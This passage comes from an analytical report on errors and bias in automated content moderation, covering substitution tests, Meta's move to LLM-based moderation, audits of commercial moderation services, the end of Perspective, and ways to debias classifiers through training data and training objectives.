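Other experiments with definitions also gave mixed results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested three older models on HateCheck and two other datasets. More detailed definitions reduced missed hate in some cases and false flags in others, depending on the model. In *Policy Over Purpose*, explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory slurs helped GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 less accurate.

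When the same study instructed ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed slurs don't break the rules, the model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It therefore cleared more harmless posts, at some risk of clearing abusive ones too. Models that wrote explanations also began to use words from the definition to justify both labels, so an explanation containing the rule's wording is poor evidence that the model applied the rule.

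### Hatred or political opinion?

One of the sentences that HateCheck labels hateful but Hy4 missed was "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country." Hy4 treated it as legitimate political commentary on immigration policy.

The case for HateCheck's label is that the sentence condemns people for where they come from, whatever they have done, and calls for their exclusion from public life. If "women" or "Muslims" replaced "immigrants", few people would call the sentence a policy opinion. In favour of Hy4's reading, countries do debate which offices immigrants may hold, and some restrict them by law. The US Constitution, for example, bars naturalised citizens from the presidency. Most democracies have no comparable debate over women's eligibility, so changing the group also changes which debates the sentence might be part of.

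The excess-error formula counts Hy4's label as an error because HateCheck gives all seven versions the same gold label. The formula shows that the model applied a different standard to immigrants, but it can't settle whether that standard is a bias or a defensible distinction, which depends on what counts as hate speech. Supporters of tighter immigration rules might see HateCheck's label as the biased one.

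The models' labels also differed from the benchmark's on abuse of individuals. All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, 9.5 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 abused an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful because they attack no protected group, while the models labelled them hate speech. The original prompt did not indicate that HateCheck used this narrower definition. Wang and Song did not rerun these sentences with the definition, so it is unclear whether adding it would have been enough to correct the labels.

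### Swapping parties, governments and causes

A political version of the test could use templates such as "___ voters are vermin" for abuse and "___ voters chose the wrong candidate" for ordinary criticism. With only two parties, the formula reduces to the difference between their error rates. If a classifier flagged 14 of 200 harmless criticisms when they named one party and 6 when they named the other, the error rate for the first party would be 4 percentage points higher.

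The gold labels need more care than they do for HateCheck, because the annotators' own politics could bias the test. Supporters of each party should label the sentences, with each person seeing only one version of each, and researchers should keep a template only if both versions get the same label.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used nearly this design in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They combined 55 hateful phrases with 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, and ran the sentences through seven moderation systems. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.417 on OpenAI's. The Mistral service's average over all groups was also 0.943, so much of the difference, which the paper presents as a striking disagreement, reflects that service's general strictness.

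Comparing groups within one system is more informative. OpenAI's service gave the same set of sentences an average score of 0.814 when they named Christians, about twice the score when they named "woke people". The difference could reflect political bias or a policy that protects religion but not ideology. Comparing "woke people" with a similar label for conservatives would better separate these explanations.

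To test whether a classifier penalises dissent, researchers would also have to vary which party is in power. They could write four versions of a criticism, directed at a Labour government, a Labour opposition, a Conservative government and a Conservative opposition. A classifier that flagged more criticism of Labour in both roles would have a partisan bias, while one that flagged more criticism of whichever party governed would be penalising dissent.

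Half of these sentences would be false at any given time, and that might affect a model's output. Using invented parties in an invented country would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the influence of whatever the model had learned about the real parties. The invented politicians in the sentiment test by Elbouanani and colleagues had the same effect.

Causes are harder to swap because few have an exact opposite. "Gun rights" and "gun control" fit the same sentence, but a march against a war has no obvious counterpart. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) instead pairs left-coded topics with right-coded ones and has a judge rate how unequally a chatbot treats them, from 0 to 2. This covers more subjects but loses the main strength of a substitution test, which is that only the swapped term differs.

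Researchers can also change the stated author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models rated their agreement with statements. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with statements about politics and international relations was about 24% lower when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it named no author. Lower agreement doesn't show that a moderation system would flag the same texts.

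### When the name changes the facts

A swap is a fair test only if the correct label stays the same, and in politics changing a name often changes whether a statement is true. Flores and Hao (2022) used this deliberately in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*. They took true statements about American politicians, replaced each Democrat with a random Republican or the reverse, and kept only the statements that became untrue. For instance, they turned "Donald Trump threatens to cancel Berkeley federal funds" into a claim about Elizabeth Warren.

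A good misinformation classifier should have changed its label every time. One BERT classifier changed it in 20% of cases and another in 4%. The second classifier's labels stayed the same 96% of the time, which shows that it wasn't checking who did what. In a test for party bias, the same result would look like strong neutrality. For sentiment tests, Elbouanani and colleagues excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as those containing "US President Donald Trump".

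Changing the group can also change what a sentence endorses. Fasching and Lelkes included positive sentences about many groups, and Mistral's service scored those about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Praise for members of a violent racist organisation may break a rule that praise for nurses does not. Swapping groups can also change how dangerous a sentence is, because some groups have more power than others. "The government should shut down the opposition's newspapers" describes something a state could do by force, while an opposition usually lacks the power to shut down the government's. If a classifier scored the government version higher, the difference could reflect the greater danger.

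Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had six models sort reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into types such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. In Nigeria, the models labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 18 to 36 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi interpret this as a bias in favour of the state.

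Much of the gap probably reflects the events themselves. One model, AfroConfliBERT, had a gap of 31 points but was 97.2% accurate on 1,000 reports, half of them about state forces. Its 28 errors could account for at most 6 of those points. The rest must already be in the reference labels. Those labels could be biased, but comparing model outputs can't establish that they are.

The substitution test also gave no sign of a large bias. When the researchers changed the actor in Cameroonian reports, for example from "police" to "unidentified armed group", about 9% of labels changed across the six models, compared with about 12% after neutral edits. The test could have missed a modest bias because it used only 45 actor swaps and 15 neutral edits per model.

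Words of condemnation had more effect. Adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed 21% of labels, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" to Cameroonian reports changed four labels out of six. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models respond to framing instead of facts. But "violating human rights" may also add factual information, since it suggests that the victims were civilians, so some of those changes could have been correct.

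### From test sentences to ordinary posts

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and make a single point. Real posts are often longer and contain sarcasm, coded language and references to earlier comments. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The excess error of 8.3 points for women was likewise measured only on 325 chosen templates. The gap in how much misogyny Hy4 misses could be larger or smaller on a real platform, where the mix of phrases would be different.

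Swapping terms in real posts is closer to actual use than swapping them in template sentences. *Lost in Moderation* compared the two by exchanging group names in templates and in posts from HateXplain. The resulting changes in commercial services' scores varied more in the real posts, probably because the new word interacted with more of the surrounding text. The scores also changed more on harmless text than on hateful text, so testing only abusive text would have understated the problem.

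This method is harder to apply to real political posts, because a post about a party usually mentions its leaders, slogans and policies as well as its name. If researchers change only the name, the new post may not make sense. It might describe a Democrat promising to build Trump's wall, for example, and the classifier could respond to that odd combination. If they change everything that identifies the party, the result is a different post, and any change in the label could come as easily from its arguments as from its politics.

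## What is known about errors in deployed moderation systems

The audits and substitution tests described so far require researchers to run the classifier on texts they choose. Large platforms generally don't allow this with their internal moderation systems, so most of what outsiders know about errors on Facebook, Instagram or X comes from leaked documents, the companies' own statements and removals that somebody noticed.

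### What a removal count leaves out

A count of removals mixes correct decisions with mistakes. If a group writes $N$ posts and a share $p$ of them break the rules, the expected number of removals is

$$R = N\left[p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\right]$$

An outsider may know how many posts a platform removed and perhaps how many were posted, but calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many posts broke the rules and how many of those the platform caught. Suppose a platform removes 500 of a protest movement's 10,000 posts. If 550 of the posts broke the rules and the platform caught 495 of them, it made five wrong removals and its false positive rate is 0.05%. If only 100 broke the rules and it caught 90, it made 410 wrong removals and the rate is 4.1%, nearly 80 times as high. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to label a random sample of all 10,000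 posts, but the removed ones are usually gone before anyone can collect them.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24.com report, cites counts by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The counts alone do not explain the increase. Meta may have become stricter or less accurate, more accounts may have broken its rules, or the group may have heard about more cases.

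Successful appeals are better evidence of errors, because someone has reviewed the decision. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a WIRED article about leaked company documents, reports that when advertisers in the Middle East and North Africa appealed against the closure of their accounts, Facebook found it had closed nearly half of them wrongly. The share of mistakes among all closures could be much lower, since people who did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal, or higher, if many wronged users gave up.

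The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually help outsiders measure these errors, because it gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms for the study of systemic risks. To calculate a classifier's false positive rate, researchers would need data on removed posts, posts that stayed up, and whether a classifier or a person made each decision. Without such records, they depend on what companies choose to disclose, and Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* criticizes platforms for often withholding details of their automated moderation or describing it misleadingly.

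### Meta's dispute with its own employees

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that Meta has already moved about half of its human review requests to language models and plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

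On November 25, 2026, The Guardian published complaints from Meta employees about the company's AI moderation. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. "Skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, handle the remaining work, and users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. Some employees also suggested that an opaque AI system can obscure how Meta reaches contentious decisions.

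Meta denied enforcing its rules according to political affiliation or advocacy. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations.

It isn't clear what counts as a mistake here. Suppose human reviewers see 1,500 posts that break the rules, correctly remove 900 of them, miss the other 600, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A system that found 10% more violations would remove 990 correctly. Its number of wrong removals depends on how Meta defined the 13%:

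| What fell by 13% | Human reviewers | New system | Wrong removals by the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong removals | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Share of all removals that are wrong | 10% | 8.7% | 94 |
| Wrong removals and missed violations together | 700 | 609 | 99 |

Meta's wording fits the first two readings best. On the third, users whose harmless posts humans would have removed gain almost nothing.

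Even the most favourable definition would leave the employees' complaint about other languages unresolved. If human reviewers wrongly removed 900 English posts and 100 Arabic ones, and the new system wrongly removed 720 and 150, the total would fall by 13% while mistakes on Arabic posts rose by half. The same could happen with any large group and small one, such as government supporters and dissidents. Meta's statement that everyone is subject to the same rules doesn't settle this either, because a classifier can apply the same rule with different error rates for different groups.

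Moderation systems can score the same content differently depending on its language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Google's Perspective rates German text as more toxic than the same content in English. Perspective can also underrate abuse in languages other than English. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. These differences would put German speakers at higher risk of wrong flags and Hindi speakers at higher risk of unchecked abuse, and an average over languages could hide both problems.

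The March announcement gives more detail about the early tests, none of which concerned political speech. The systems detected 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. They also caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results may not carry over to political posts, because fake login pages and sexual solicitation are probably easier to define than incitement or praise of a banned group. Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but the announcement included no error rates by language or viewpoint.

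The employees described mistakes without giving error rates, and they may notice the system's failures more than its successes because colleagues have lost their jobs to it. Meta says language models are better than its older classifiers at recognising satire or new slang, which could well be true. The leaked documents about Arabic suggest that human reviewers did badly on the same posts, which would make them a weak standard of comparison.

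### Arabic posts and the 77% figure

The best-known figure comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to journalists and others. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. News organisations described the figure differently. WIRED traced it to a December 2020 document and reported that the algorithms "wrongly flag posts" 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, attributed the mistaken flags to human moderators.

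These versions differ on who made the errors and whether the posts were flagged or deleted, and they don't make clear what the 77% is a share of. Taken literally, EFF's wording describes a false positive rate, which would mean that Facebook deleted about three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. That is hard to believe of a working platform. More plausibly, 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, which is a precision of 23%.

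The two readings are very far apart. Suppose one Arabic post in 1,000 really broke the terrorism rules and the system caught 80% of those. By the identity that links precision to the error rates, a precision of 23% gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot\frac{0.77}{0.23}\cdot 0.8 \approx 0.0027$$

or about one harmless post in 370. WIRED called the performance worse than a coin flip, but with violations this rare, flagging posts by coin flip would produce flags that were wrong 99.9% of the time. A precision of 23% would still be a serious failure. Most people whose posts were flagged would have done nothing wrong, and those who wrote often about armed groups would presumably have faced the highest risk. The figure also can't show by itself that Facebook treated Arabic worse than other languages. That would take the same measurement for Hebrew or English, with similar samples of posts.

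Other passages in the documents do point to harm to political speech. One, quoted by The Independent, is an admission that Facebook was "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic" and that this limited users' participation in political speech.

### Classifier, policy or staff

A Palestinian journalist's post can be wrongly removed for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a classifier error. The leaked documents contain evidence of all three.

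MPR News quotes a document that attributes "a lot of false positives" to AI filters in the Middle East. These are classifier errors as this report uses the term, but the news accounts don't identify the type of model, so the errors can't be counted as evidence about transformers in particular.

Human moderators also made mistakes. According to the same story, many were Moroccans who struggled with the roughly 30 dialects of Arabic and sometimes relied on Google Translate. If Facebook trained its next classifier on their decisions, the classifier would learn their mistakes, but the story doesn't establish that Facebook did this.

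The third cause is the policy. Facebook kept a list of dangerous individuals and organisations, and The Independent reports that posts could be removed for criticising, satirising or merely mentioning groups on it. A classifier that deleted a satirical post about a listed group would have applied this rule correctly. An audit that used the rule as its gold standard would record no error, and retraining the classifier to follow the rule more accurately could increase such removals.

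For some errors, it is unclear whether a trained classifier was responsible. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Facebook apologised and said its algorithms had confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a militant group. A trained classifier could make this mistake by relying on the shared name, but so could a simple, carelessly compiled list of banned terms. The two causes would need different remedies, and the company's explanation isn't detailed enough to tell which one applied.

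The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended an independent examination of these events. Meta then commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, and asked it to consider whether Meta had applied its policies without bias (Meta, 2022). BSR published its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, in September 2022. According to Lawfare, BSR attributed the effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users both to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations and to error. Meta's interpretation of its obligations is a matter of policy, which a more accurate model would not change.

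The digital rights group Access Now took the review as proof that Meta's censorship of Palestinian content is "fundamentally biased". The finding about legal obligations partly supports that charge in a way an error rate could not, because a rule can burden one side of a conflict even when moderators apply it perfectly. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It was still assessing six, and it declined the last, which asked it to fund public research on how platform rules should relate to counterterrorism law.

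York and McSherry write that researchers in the region still report excessive removals, and that ways to get a post restored have nearly disappeared. Their account of appeals matches what Meta employees told The Guardian, but it also gives no current error rate.

### Five services that outsiders could test

Smaller websites often buy moderation services from technology companies, and researchers can measure these services' error rates by sending them texts with known labels. *Lost in Moderation*, the audit mentioned earlier, tested five services this way in 2024 with over five million queries. The table gives its results, in per cent, for three collections of human-written text. "Flagged" is the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, and "missed" is the share of hateful or toxic texts that the service did not flag.

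| Service | Civil Comments, flagged | missed | HateXplain, flagged | missed | SBIC, flagged | missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 61.2 | 10.3 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 41.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 42.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

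A service's false positive rate depends on the text it is tested on. Perspective's was 3% on one collection and 42% on another, partly because the auditors used only the Civil Comments posts on which all annotators agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Civil Comments was also published by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. Jigsaw's documentation reports AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. The audit found a matching 0.97 on Civil Comments, but only 0.70 on HateXplain and 0.74 on SBIC. A company that tests a classifier on text like its training data can honestly report results that its customers will not get. The same caution applies to Meta's internal tests.

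Some of the recorded errors are disagreements about labels. Two of the auditors read a sample of the false positives from HateXplain and a fourth, partly machine-written collection. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of these to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Accounting for these cases lowers the false positive rates somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain Google's.

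Differences between groups were sometimes extreme. The machine-written collection contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jews, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised a sentence's score by an average of 0.24, while replacing it with the broader label for LGBTQ+ people raised it by 0.05.

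All eight groups in the audit were identity groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people, so the results show errors by targeted group and provide little evidence about political viewpoints. The results also cover only the services. Each website that uses one sets its own threshold and decides whether to remove a flagged post, hold it for a moderator or stop recommending it. Jigsaw advises customers against full automation, while Google warns in its documentation that its scores may not be reliable and leaves customers to decide how to use them.

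Outsiders can now test these services mainly because the companies sell access, which the auditors note can be slow or expensive. The European right to platform data may not help, because it covers very large platforms and, as the auditors read it, excludes separate moderation services such as Perspective. Outside tests also can't trace a particular bias to its source without the training data or annotation records, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI don't disclose which models their services use.

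### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective, one of the five services, will stop working after December 31, 2026, and that the company won't help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it and another 140 used it as a research tool to measure online discussion, filter training text for language models or score the models' output.

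These studies were hard to repeat exactly even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving its versions fixed names. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier check in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. If someone repeated a bias audit a year later and found a smaller gap, they couldn't be sure whether the original result was wrong or the model had changed, and after December nobody will be able to run either version.

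Some audits will still be repeatable. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Anyone who has the texts and their labels can recalculate error rates for different groups, at any threshold. But the archive contains record identifiers instead of texts, and deleted posts may be impossible to recover. Researchers who saved their own scores can also calculate error rates by having people label a sample of the scored posts. The comparison of conservative posts on Truth Social and Reddit, which assumed equal errors on both platforms, could still be checked this way if its scores survive.

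Researchers will not be able to answer new questions about the model. A substitution test needs a score for each altered sentence, so nobody will be able to swap party names in a criticism of the government and send both versions to Perspective. The archive will also be of limited use for studying dissenting text unless its datasets include the date, country and authority concerned. This is a loss for research on politics, where Perspective performed poorly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which its F1 score against human judgments of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

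Replacements for Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and may share their biases, but researchers can keep a copy of it. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the model behind the service's general-purpose name without users seeing a change. Auditors should therefore save every score and the date of each query. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release its past models and annotation guidelines, which would make new tests possible and might explain why Perspective over-flagged some dialects.

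### Suspensions of conservatives

The claim that platforms are biased against American conservatives rests largely on unequal sanctions. For example, Twitter more often suspended users who had posted a pro-Trump hashtag. Mosleh and colleagues offer another explanation, that these users also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A platform that punished users for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would suspend more of this group.

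The gap remained when politically balanced panels rated the news sites, and the researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which together covered 16 countries. Left-leaning bias among raters is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference in behaviour. Concluding that this difference explains the suspensions requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that Twitter punished accounts for sharing low-quality links, or for conduct that goes with it. If it suspended most of these accounts for spam or threats, link sharing would matter only to the extent that the same people did both. A second assumption is that the quality of a site can serve as a proxy for the truth of a post. Renault and colleagues point out that most posts contain no link, and a link to an unreliable site may lead to an accurate article.

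The argument also depends on how the links were spread among users. In a sample of 100 users from each camp, 20 Trump supporters and five Biden supporters might have shared ten bad links each, for totals of 200 and 50. A neutral platform that suspended all of them would suspend 20% of one camp and 5% of the other. If instead only ten Trump supporters had shared bad links, 20 each, the totals would be the same. The platform could then reach the same suspension rates by suspending all the users who shared bad links, plus ten Trump supporters who had shared none. The false positive rates would be 11% for Trump supporters and zero for Biden supporters. Fourfold gaps in links and suspensions are therefore compatible with either fair treatment or severe bias.

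The last assumption is that the platform chose an appropriate rule to enforce. Balanced panels can check whether a rule against unreliable news targets the right sites, but not whether the platform should have chosen that rule over another. If left-wing users more often broke rules that the platform rarely enforced, each decision could be correct while enforcement as a whole still favored them.

Community Notes does not rely on site ratings because users of X assess individual posts. Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 proposed notes, 60% of which concerned posts by Republicans. A note is rated helpful only if users with opposing views agree on it. This happened for 10.4% of notes on Republican posts and 6.8% of notes on Democratic posts, so Republican posts accounted for 70% of the helpful notes. If Democrats had just been writing unfair notes about their opponents, the agreement requirement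 should have lowered the Republican share. This is good evidence that misleading posts were more common among Republicans, though users still chose which posts to examine. It is not evidence about any classifier, since people wrote and judged the notes.

Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out bias by the platform, and that the users they studied were not typical of Americans. Their press release nevertheless states at one point that the asymmetry should not be attributed to partisan bias, which is more than the data can support. To test for bias directly, researchers would need Twitter's reasons for each suspension and a comparison of users from both camps who had behaved alike. To test a classifier for bias, they would also need to know which suspensions began with an automated flag.

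## Corrections to training data and training objectives

Developers who control a classifier's training can try to prevent biased errors as well as measure them. They can change the training data by correcting labels, giving some texts more weight or adding new texts. They can also change the objective, the quantity that training minimizes, which normally measures only disagreement with the gold labels.

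### Relabelling

Relabelling acts directly on annotators' bias, which most other corrections leave in place. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared relabelling with automated methods that keep the original labels. The models are now old, but few studies since have made the same comparison. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets from a collection of 86,000, of which annotators had labelled 32,000 toxic, and measured how often it flagged harmless tweets in African American English.

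One automated method trained the main model alongside a small one that received only each tweet's estimated dialect. The small model accounted for what dialect alone could predict, so training pushed the main model less toward learning those patterns. The researchers then discarded the small model. Other methods kept only a third of the training tweets, such as those that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from easy examples.

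The researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite African American English tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English.

| Training data or method | Harmless African American English tweets flagged | F1, all tweets | Gap in flag rates between Black and white authors, in points |
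|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 92.3% | 5.4 |
| Added dialect-only model | 16.1% | 92.3% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 92.2% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 92.6% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 91.6% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures of bias, though it beat training on the hardest third by only one point on false positives. The last column comes from a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The small loss in F1 may be partly an artefact, because the test set kept its original labels and so penalised the classifier for accepting tweets that annotators had wrongly called toxic. The study does not report whether relabelling made the classifier miss more real abuse in African American English. The researchers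 agreed with 84% of the 50 changed labels they checked, and they advised against using the method in practice.

This method works only if a tweet's toxicity stays the same when its dialect changes. Dissenting text can't be translated in the same way, because changing the opinion changes what the text says. Developers would have to collect new judgements from annotators of different political views and decide how to combine them. Even perfect labels would not remove the associations learned in pretraining or the shortcuts that come from having too few examples of counter-speech.

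Zhou and colleagues also used the two-model method against shortcuts based on swear words. The false positive rate on tweets containing swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate on tweets that merely mentioned a minority group rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) did not test classification, but it found similar side effects in ten language models, where reducing one kind of stereotype often affected others.

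### Reweighting and adding swapped examples

Reweighting makes some training texts count more than others. In the earlier example, the word "vermin" appeared in 100 abusive posts and 45 harmless ones. Counting each of those harmless posts 20 times would give them a total weight of 900 and lower the abusive share of posts with "vermin" from 69% to 10%, about the same as in the whole collection. The word alone would then be almost useless for predicting abuse. But the classifier would also lose a useful clue to real abuse, and any wrong label among those 45 posts would count 20 times too.

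Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training texts with one term changed, such as "Muslims" replaced by "Christians", and gives each copy the same label as the original. It requires a list of terms to swap but no information about who wrote the texts.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested both approaches on BERT with Civil Comments. The table shows the results for comments mentioning Black or white people. The gaps are differences between the two groups' error rates, and the last column shows how far the model's probability moved, on average, when the group mentioned was swapped.

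| Training method | Accuracy | False positive gap, in points | False negative gap, in points | Change after a swap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Balancing the groups | 79.3% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Balancing groups and labels together | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Adding swapped examples | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |

Adding swapped examples nearly eliminated the effect of swapping the group, so the model would do very well on a substitution test. Yet the gaps in false positive and false negative rates both grew, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. One possible reason is that real comments about Black and white people differ in more than the group's name, so treating the names alike does not equalize the error rates. The results differed for religion, where the same method narrowed the false negative gap and left the false positive gap almost unchanged.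 No method that Wang and colleagues tried improved every measure.

Augmentation can also spread annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly labeled a criticism of one party as toxic, the classifier learns from the party-swapped copy to flag the same criticism of the other party. The partisan gap then shrinks because the classifier wrongly flags criticism of both parties.

Building the list of terms takes local knowledge. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) could not reuse an English list unchanged, because some of the groups on it, such as Sikhs, were irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands. Political names are even harder to handle. For their sentiment test, Elbouanani and colleagues removed sentences that a swap would make ungrammatical or false, and wrote male and female versions by hand. A training set would need the same screening and rewriting for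 thousands of texts.

Having a language model write new training examples is cheaper but may not help. In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (2025), adding 1,200 machine-written examples made a classifier of populist language worse. Adding a hand-picked subset of 500 worked about as well as repeating existing examples. The study measured accuracy, not bias, but its categories included attacks on elites, which resemble some dissenting text.

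The effect of added examples also depends on when developers add them. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) cites evidence that augmenting a pretrained model's data often hides the model's bias and has limited effect on classifiers later fine-tuned from it.

### Filtering out political text

Developers can also delete training texts that might bias a model. Removing the training posts that named politicians narrowed the gaps in the Polish emotion model, but that was a small deletion from one labelled dataset. A broader filter for partisan text in pretraining data could remove viewpoints along with the bias.

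Suppose a collection holds 9,000 mainstream texts and 1,000 dissenting ones. A filter for heated or partisan language keeps 80% of the mainstream texts and 40% of the dissenting ones, because dissenters more often attack people in power. The dissenting share falls from 10% to 5.3%. A model pretrained on the remaining text sees fewer examples of how dissenters use slogans, irony or the names of their opponents, and may misread dissenting texts more often. The filter is also a classifier, so its false positives affect which groups' texts are removed.

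Toxicity filtering raises a similar concern. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites a study titled "Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices". Lerner and Yvon found that language models already predict the words of smaller and radical parties less well, which makes the concern more plausible for political text. Their finding does not show that filtering would increase classification errors, and some partisan text probably does teach harmful associations. Adding underrepresented viewpoints instead of removing text would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide which viewpoints to add and how much of each.

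### Penalising different scores for paired texts

Augmentation only shows the classifier that two versions of a text share a label. A paired-text penalty makes any difference between their scores costly in itself. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used the loss

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \left|g(x)-g(x')\right|$$

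Here $J$ is the ordinary loss for text $x$ with gold label $y$, $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of toxicity, and $g(x)$ is the same prediction in log-odds. The text $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with the identity term swapped at random, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their standard classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" one of 0.02. The log-odds are 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. Suppose the first sentence is in the training data, labelled harmless, and $\lambda$ is 1. Its ordinary loss is $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$, so the total loss is 11.70.

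A training step moves each prediction in the direction that lowers the total. For simplicity, suppose it changes the log-odds directly, by half the slope of the loss. The slope for the first sentence is 0.98 from the ordinary loss plus 1 from the penalty. The swapped sentence has a slope of −1, from the penalty alone:

$$3.89 - 0.5(0.98+1) = 2.90 \qquad -3.89 + 0.5(1) = -3.39$$

The probabilities become 0.95 and 0.03, and the total loss falls to 9.25. The penalty lowers one score and raises the other, even though both sentences are harmless. In the actual experiment, with $\lambda$ at 5, both sentences ended at 0.14.

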